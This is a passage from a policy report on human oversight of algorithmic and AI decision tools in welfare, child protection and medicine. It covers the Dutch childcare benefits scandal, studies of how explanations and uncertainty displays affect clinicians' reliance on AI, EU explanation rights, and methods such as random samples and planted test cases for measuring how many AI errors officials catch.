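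A narrower racial gap in investigations is not necessarily fairer, because children in one group may be in more danger. But part of the gap is hard to justify. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that, before the tool was introduced, reports about Black children were 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children at the same risk of future maltreatment.

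Unlike most fraud investigators, Allegheny's staff decided on reports with low scores as well as high ones, so they could choose to investigate a family that the tool had scored too low. They could also consider the new allegation, which the score did not use. This takes a lot of work, and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) notes the irony that a tool meant to help staff has left them to correct its bias.

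### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a discriminatory system ran for years without officials or courts stopping it. From 2013, the tax administration used a model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority reported that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which it found unlawful and discriminatory. The administration did need to know whether a foreign applicant was living in the country lawfully, but it could have checked that without treating all non-Dutch applicants as riskier. The administration stopped using the indicator in October 2018, and the authority fined it €2.75 million in December 2021.

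Staff checked the applications with the highest scores by hand. According to a 2021 investigation by Amnesty International, staff were not told why a score was high. An official could therefore find a missing receipt and think the check was justified, without knowing that the applicant's nationality had helped get the application selected for review.

The model was only one way families came under suspicion. A separate team investigated childcare agencies for organised fraud and treated their customers as suspects too. In a 2014 case that the National Ombudsman later examined, the administration stopped payments to parents before establishing whether they had done anything wrong. The data protection authority found that the administration had also used nationality unlawfully in fraud investigations.

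A parent who couldn't prove payment of a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, and many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. This rule would still have ruined people if the administration had chosen families at random, although random selection would have spread the damage more evenly.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the administration, wrote that it had acted wrongly in the 2014 case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The Ombudsman also called for compensation that August. Appeals mostly failed because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Judges, like caseworkers, saw one family at a time, each with incomplete paperwork. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented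 Injustice") that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all failed these parents. The government resigned the next month.

The state has promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim. Nearly 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 of them. At the start of 2026, many were still waiting for compensation for their actual losses. By then, Palmen had become the minister in charge of redress.

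### Safeguards for the whole list

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the joint results of people and AI instead of relying on individual reviewers. The EU Policy Lab's summary of the study (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. In a benefits agency, this means counting how many people in each group the system flags, how many of them officials investigate, and how many they clear.

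Such counts would show that the agency in the example investigates 40% of honest people in one group and 10% in the other. They take little staff time, but require data on origin or disability that agencies often don't hold and may not be allowed to use. A national statistics office can sometimes solve this by matching the agency's list with its own records and returning only totals. It is harder to answer an agency that says one group makes more mistakes. Monitoring the flagged cases can't settle this, because nobody knows how many mistakes the unflagged cases contain.

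An agency can use a random comparison sample to stop a discriminatory score. It sets aside some checks for people chosen by lottery and compares the results with those for people selected by the score. For example, an agency that makes 5,000 checks a year might find overpayments in 10% of the checks selected by the score and 5% of the random checks.

| How the agency chooses 5,000 people | Overpayments found | Honest people checked |
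|---|---|---|
| By score | 500 | 4,500 |
| 4,500 by score, 500 at random | 475 | 4,525 |
| All at random | 250 | 4,750 |

With the random sample, the agency finds at most about 25 fewer overpayments a year, and the loss is smaller if the sample replaces the checks with the lowest scores. With 250 people from each group, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 4 percentage points, falling to about 2 points after four years. The agency would therefore discover a large distortion quickly but take longer to discover a small one.

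Agencies may object that they have no grounds to investigate someone picked by lottery. That is a good reason to keep random checks light, for instance by starting with records the agency already has, but not to avoid them altogether. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions already reviews random samples of benefit claims to estimate fraud and error.

Choosing everyone at random gives all honest claimants the same chance of a check. It also removes the suspicion that comes with a high score. But in this example it halves the number of overpayments found, so to find 500 the agency would have to check 9,500 honest people instead of 4,500. France's family benefits agency argues that random selection would also put pressure on certain groups. It would mean more checks on well-off households than now, but it couldn't make an honest single parent more likely to be checked than an honest couple.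 Its main drawback is that it misses more overpayments, and how many more depends on how good the score is. An agency that has never tried random checks can't know how many more it would miss without its score.

Another alternative is a simple published rule, such as checking everyone whose declared income is at least €300 a month below what their employer reported. Claimants can understand such a rule and challenge it in court, and officials can see why a file was selected. However, the rule misses other kinds of overpayment, and agencies worry that people who know the threshold will stay just below it. A few random checks below the threshold would reduce that incentive.

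Simple rules can discriminate too. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a few criteria, including type of education, age and distance to the parents' home, to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Students with a migration background faced checks far more often than others, and in March 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. Robodebt's averaging rule was also simple, and it was unlawful.

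For an agency that wants to keep its score, the best option is probably a random sample together with group-level monitoring, which costs little and can show whether the score exaggerates the risk in one group, something reviewers can't determine. Officials should still review each case before payments stop or an investigator visits. If the sample shows that the score finds few more overpayments than random selection, or exaggerates the risk in one group, the agency should switch to random checks or a published rule while it looks for the cause. None of these methods makes a harsh penalty fair, so the agency also has to limit the penalty for an honest mistake.

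## What must be visible, and to whom?

An overseer needs evidence that distinguishes the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones. The person affected needs a reason for the decision that they can check and dispute, and the public needs to know how often the system is wrong and about whom. Anyone checking the oversight needs to know what share of the AI's errors the overseer catches, which a count of overrides doesn't measure.

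### Do explanations help the overseer?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the largest recent experiment on this question in radiology, reports mixed results. The experiment randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

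| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with brief reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

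The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this very well. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none, though they followed its correct diagnoses slightly more often.

GPT-4 was also right about one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points between those two groups. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the output was correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but that excluded the cases where the format could matter most. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

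In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate. Participants got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. The lay participants in the experiment on persuasive explanations discussed earlier did no better with explanations either.

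A cited source should be more useful than an argument, because the overseer can check it against something outside the model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their mind. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the sources worked in both directions:

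| | A source seemed to support the AI's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was reasonable to give weight to the sources, since the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. But a wrong answer with a convincing source looks just like a right one. The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the supporting sources were not randomly assigned, so some physicians may have judged that a source supported an answer because they already found the answer plausible.

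### Does it help to show uncertainty?

A stated probability is informative only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the outputs marked "70%" are right. The overseer must also be able to use it, for example by spending more time on doubtful cases.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the argument, or shading on each doubtful word. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more, and figures for each step made them check fewer outside sources. None of the formats reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were too hard for lay people. The study used the model's own uncertainty estimates without selecting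 the good ones, so it tested common practice rather than the effect of well-calibrated estimates.

Even experts can accept an AI's errors when they see its uncertainty. In a small study in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts saw an uncertainty score beside each classification of a blood cell, but still agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the errors had low uncertainty scores, which would reassure anyone who trusted the scores. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians trusted an AI's outlines more when they could see its uncertainty, and reviewed each one in 39 seconds instead of 45. The faster review is an improvement only if the time was saved on correct outlines.

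*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises research that helps explain these results. People often struggle with the cases on which the AI has low confidence, so a warning directs them to cases they can't judge either. The accuracy they have seen also influences them more than the AI's stated confidence.

The format in which an AI expresses uncertainty may matter. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin-cancer screening study in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when it expressed uncertainty as a frequency. The benefits officer in the first section could see "of 100 claims flagged like this one, about 8 turn out to be fraudulent", which makes the low base rate much clearer than a score of 80 does.

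Even a calibrated score doesn't show that an equally good model might have scored the same person differently. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether this affects admissions at a selective US university. They trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of 19,545 applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw a single score from one of the two models, chosen at random, with no indication of its uncertainty.

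When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). The data rule out an effect much larger than one point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score, so one extra point would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect on the class as a whole than against an effect that an applicant would care about.

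The university used the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no cut-off. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers discounted small differences in the score or mostly ignored it. When an agency investigates everyone above a threshold, its officials can't discount small differences, because the choice of model has already determined who is on the list. The agency could at least find out which of those people an equally good model would not flag, and show this to its officials.

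### What the person affected can ask for

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when a decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This would cover a claimant whose benefits an agency stopped after an AI system flagged possible fraud, but not a patient whose scan went through bleed-detection software, because medical devices are classified as high-risk by a route other than Annex III.

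It isn't clear whether people can use this right yet. Before the July amendments, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave a start date of 2 August 2026. The amendments did not change the Act's general start date, according to the privacy think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates for high-risk systems apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, the right already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so an agency could argue that the right covers nothing until December 2027.

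Data protection law already offers something similar for automated decisions. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

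According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling requires the firm to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law can't make a general exception to the right to an explanation for trade secrets.

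The two rights partly complement each other. The GDPR right covers automated decisions, including scores that someone else relies on heavily, while Article 86 can also cover decisions that officials make themselves with an AI's help. Article 86 doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be. The consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must be able to use the explanation to challenge the decision.

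An explanation of a benefits flag could meet that standard in two sentences:

> Our computer system selected your claim for a check because you declared €1,100 for March and your employer reported €1,450. An official then suspended your payments. The system would not have selected your claim if the two amounts had matched. If your employer's figure is wrong, please send us your March payslip.

The claimant can check both amounts, knows what would have changed the result, and can see which step a person was responsible for. A formula is more precise but much less useful, because few claimants could do anything with a coefficient of 0.64 for benefits above €1,400 a month. A list of variables, such as "income, address, household and assets", applies to every claimant, including those the system didn't flag.

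Many scores don't depend on a single decisive fact. Under a model like the French one, an honest explanation might be that the claimant has a child over 19 and receives more than €1,400 a month in benefits. She has no error to correct, but she learns that the agency selected her for her circumstances and not for anything she did, which would help her bring a discrimination complaint. The agency should check such explanations by running the model again with the stated facts changed, since reasons staff write afterwards can be plausible but false. Even from a true explanation, she can't learn whether the system flags people like her too often, because that requires figures on everyone else.

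### What the public can learn from registers and source code

Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register explains the process fairly well. An outsider can learn that the system used data on people's addresses, housing, income, assets and previous benefits. One employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff could also refer an application that the system hadn't flagged. The entry links to the data protection assessment.

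However, the entry doesn't include the weight of each data point, the threshold or the error rates, and it gives no figures to support its claims about fairness. It also omits the results of the pilot, so a resident who relied on the entry wouldn't know that the pilot had gone badly.

The French agency CNAF went further on 15 January 2026 by publishing its current model's source code, which it had previously refused to do, according to La Quadrature du Net. With working code and the model's coefficients, outsiders can compare the scores of two invented households that differ in one respect, such as the presence of a second parent. They can also check whether the agency's public description of the model is true.

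Code alone can't show how many real families have high scores, how often checks on them find an overpayment, or what officials do with the files. The evidence about which groups the French score selects came from the agency's internal study, which the campaigners obtained separately.

| What an outsider wants to know | Amsterdam's register entry | Source code with coefficients | Results by group |
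|---|---|---|---|
| Which data the system uses | In outline | Yes | No |
| How much each fact changes a score | No | Yes | No |
| How often it flags honest people in each group | No | No | Yes |
| Whether officials reject wrong flags | No | No | Only with staff decisions and later outcomes |

Agencies object that disclosure helps people game the system, for example by declaring an amount just under a threshold. This is a real risk for facts that claimants report themselves and the agency can't verify. It is much smaller for a child's age or a salary that the employer reports, because claimants can't easily change these without the agency noticing. Disclosure can also help claimants avoid the honest mistakes behind many overpayments, by showing them which mistakes lead to a check.

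An agency can reduce the remaining risk without keeping everything secret. It could withhold the exact threshold and publish a model's code when it retires the model. In the meantime, it could give a court or independent auditor full access, much as the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling provides for trade secrets. The gaming argument is weakest against publishing results by group. Knowing that an agency investigated 15% of honest claimants in one group and 7% in another doesn't help anyone cheat, and that comparison is probably the most useful thing the public could learn.

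### Measuring the overseer

Suppose an AI makes 30 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no cases and an official overrides it 30 times. The override rate is 3%, exactly the AI's error rate, which may look reassuring. But it is compatible with very different results:

| Overrides that correct an error | AI errors left | New errors by the official | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
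| 15 of 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 0 of 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* presents a fall from 87.6% to 33.3% as an improvement, but a fall like that could also mean clinicians had stopped checking.

Chanda and colleagues used two measures that are more informative: how often physicians who were initially wrong adopted correct advice, and how often physicians who were initially right resisted wrong advice. Both were about 64%. An organisation can calculate them only if it records people's answers before they see the AI's, and eventually learns the right answer.

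Blind re-decision needs only a random sample of finished cases, including those where the official agreed with the AI and those the AI never flagged. A second qualified person decides each case from the original file, without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. A third person or new evidence settles any disagreement. If the first officials were wrong mainly where the AI was also wrong, and the blind reviewers got those cases right, the AI's output has probably been misleading officials.

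This method measures mistakes on real cases, but it has two weaknesses. A second reader of the same incomplete file may make the same mistake, so for some cases the organisation has to get new evidence, such as a payslip. Also, if the AI is wrong in 3% of cases, a sample of 100 will contain only about three of its errors, far too few to estimate how many the officials catch.

Planted test cases solve the second problem. The organisation mixes old cases with known answers into the normal worklist, each with an AI output that is known to be wrong. If staff catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, and the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of

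0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50) = 0.40 ± 0.14

or roughly 26% to 54%. If the AI makes 30 errors per 1,000 cases and staff catch real errors at the same rate, about 18 get through, or anywhere from 14 to 22 within that margin. With 200 planted errors, the margin would shrink to about 7 points either way.

The details affect whether the result means anything:

- The errors should be ones the system really made, not invented ones.
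- They should be rare. Fifty planted errors among 5,000 cases are less likely to put people on alert than fifty among 200.
- The worklist also needs planted cases with correct outputs. Otherwise an official who rejected everything would get a perfect result.
- Nobody should receive a letter or lose a payment because of a test, and staff should know that tests take place, though not which cases they are.

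Managers shouldn't rank individual staff on a few test cases. Someone who catches 4 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%.

### Watching for change and for unequal errors

A good test result can go out of date as cases, software or staff change, which is called drift. The quickest signs to check are the share of cases flagged and the spread of scores, because neither requires knowing the right answers. If a fraud model that normally flags 11% of claims suddenly flags 16%, someone should find out why before officials work through the list. A steady flag rate is weaker evidence that the model is still as accurate as before, because it can flag the same number of people and be wrong about more of them. So the organisation also has to repeat the blind reviews and planted tests.

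Each model update should be checked separately, because a retrained model could score people differently even if its overall accuracy stays about the same. The two admissions models were about equally accurate overall but scored most applicants differently. Before switching to a retrained model, an agency can run the old and new versions on the same cases and review the people who would be newly flagged or no longer flagged.

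Overall figures can also hide differences between groups. An official might catch half of the wrong flags on one group and a quarter of those on another. To reliably detect a gap between catch rates of 40% and 30%, an agency would need roughly 350 planted errors for each group. In a smaller test, the agency could give different officials the same planted file with only the name or place of birth changed. If they cleared the file more often under a Dutch name than under a Moroccan one, the agency would have direct evidence of selective adherence, which ordinary monitoring can easily miss.

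### Why public trust is no substitute

People are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review article in a psychology magazine, finds strong evidence for this but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. It gives the example of two hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatment, where only one has doctors review the plans. Patients may trust that hospital more because they expect a doctor to correct mistakes, consider their circumstances, explain the plan and answer for it. Those expectations are mistaken if the doctor can't change the plan or doesn't understand it.

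Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. The human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

A hospital or agency can gain public trust by announcing human review, whether or not the review catches errors. That weakens its incentive to pay for the time, training and testing that effective review needs. Trust can also remove another safeguard, since a patient who believes a doctor has checked the AI's diagnosis has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

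Publishing the measurements would tie trust more closely to performance. Besides stating that an official reviews every flag, an agency could report that its officials caught 20 of 50 known errors in the latest test and wrongly rejected 3 of 50 correct flags. Some people would justifiably trust the agency less after reading that 30 errors got through.
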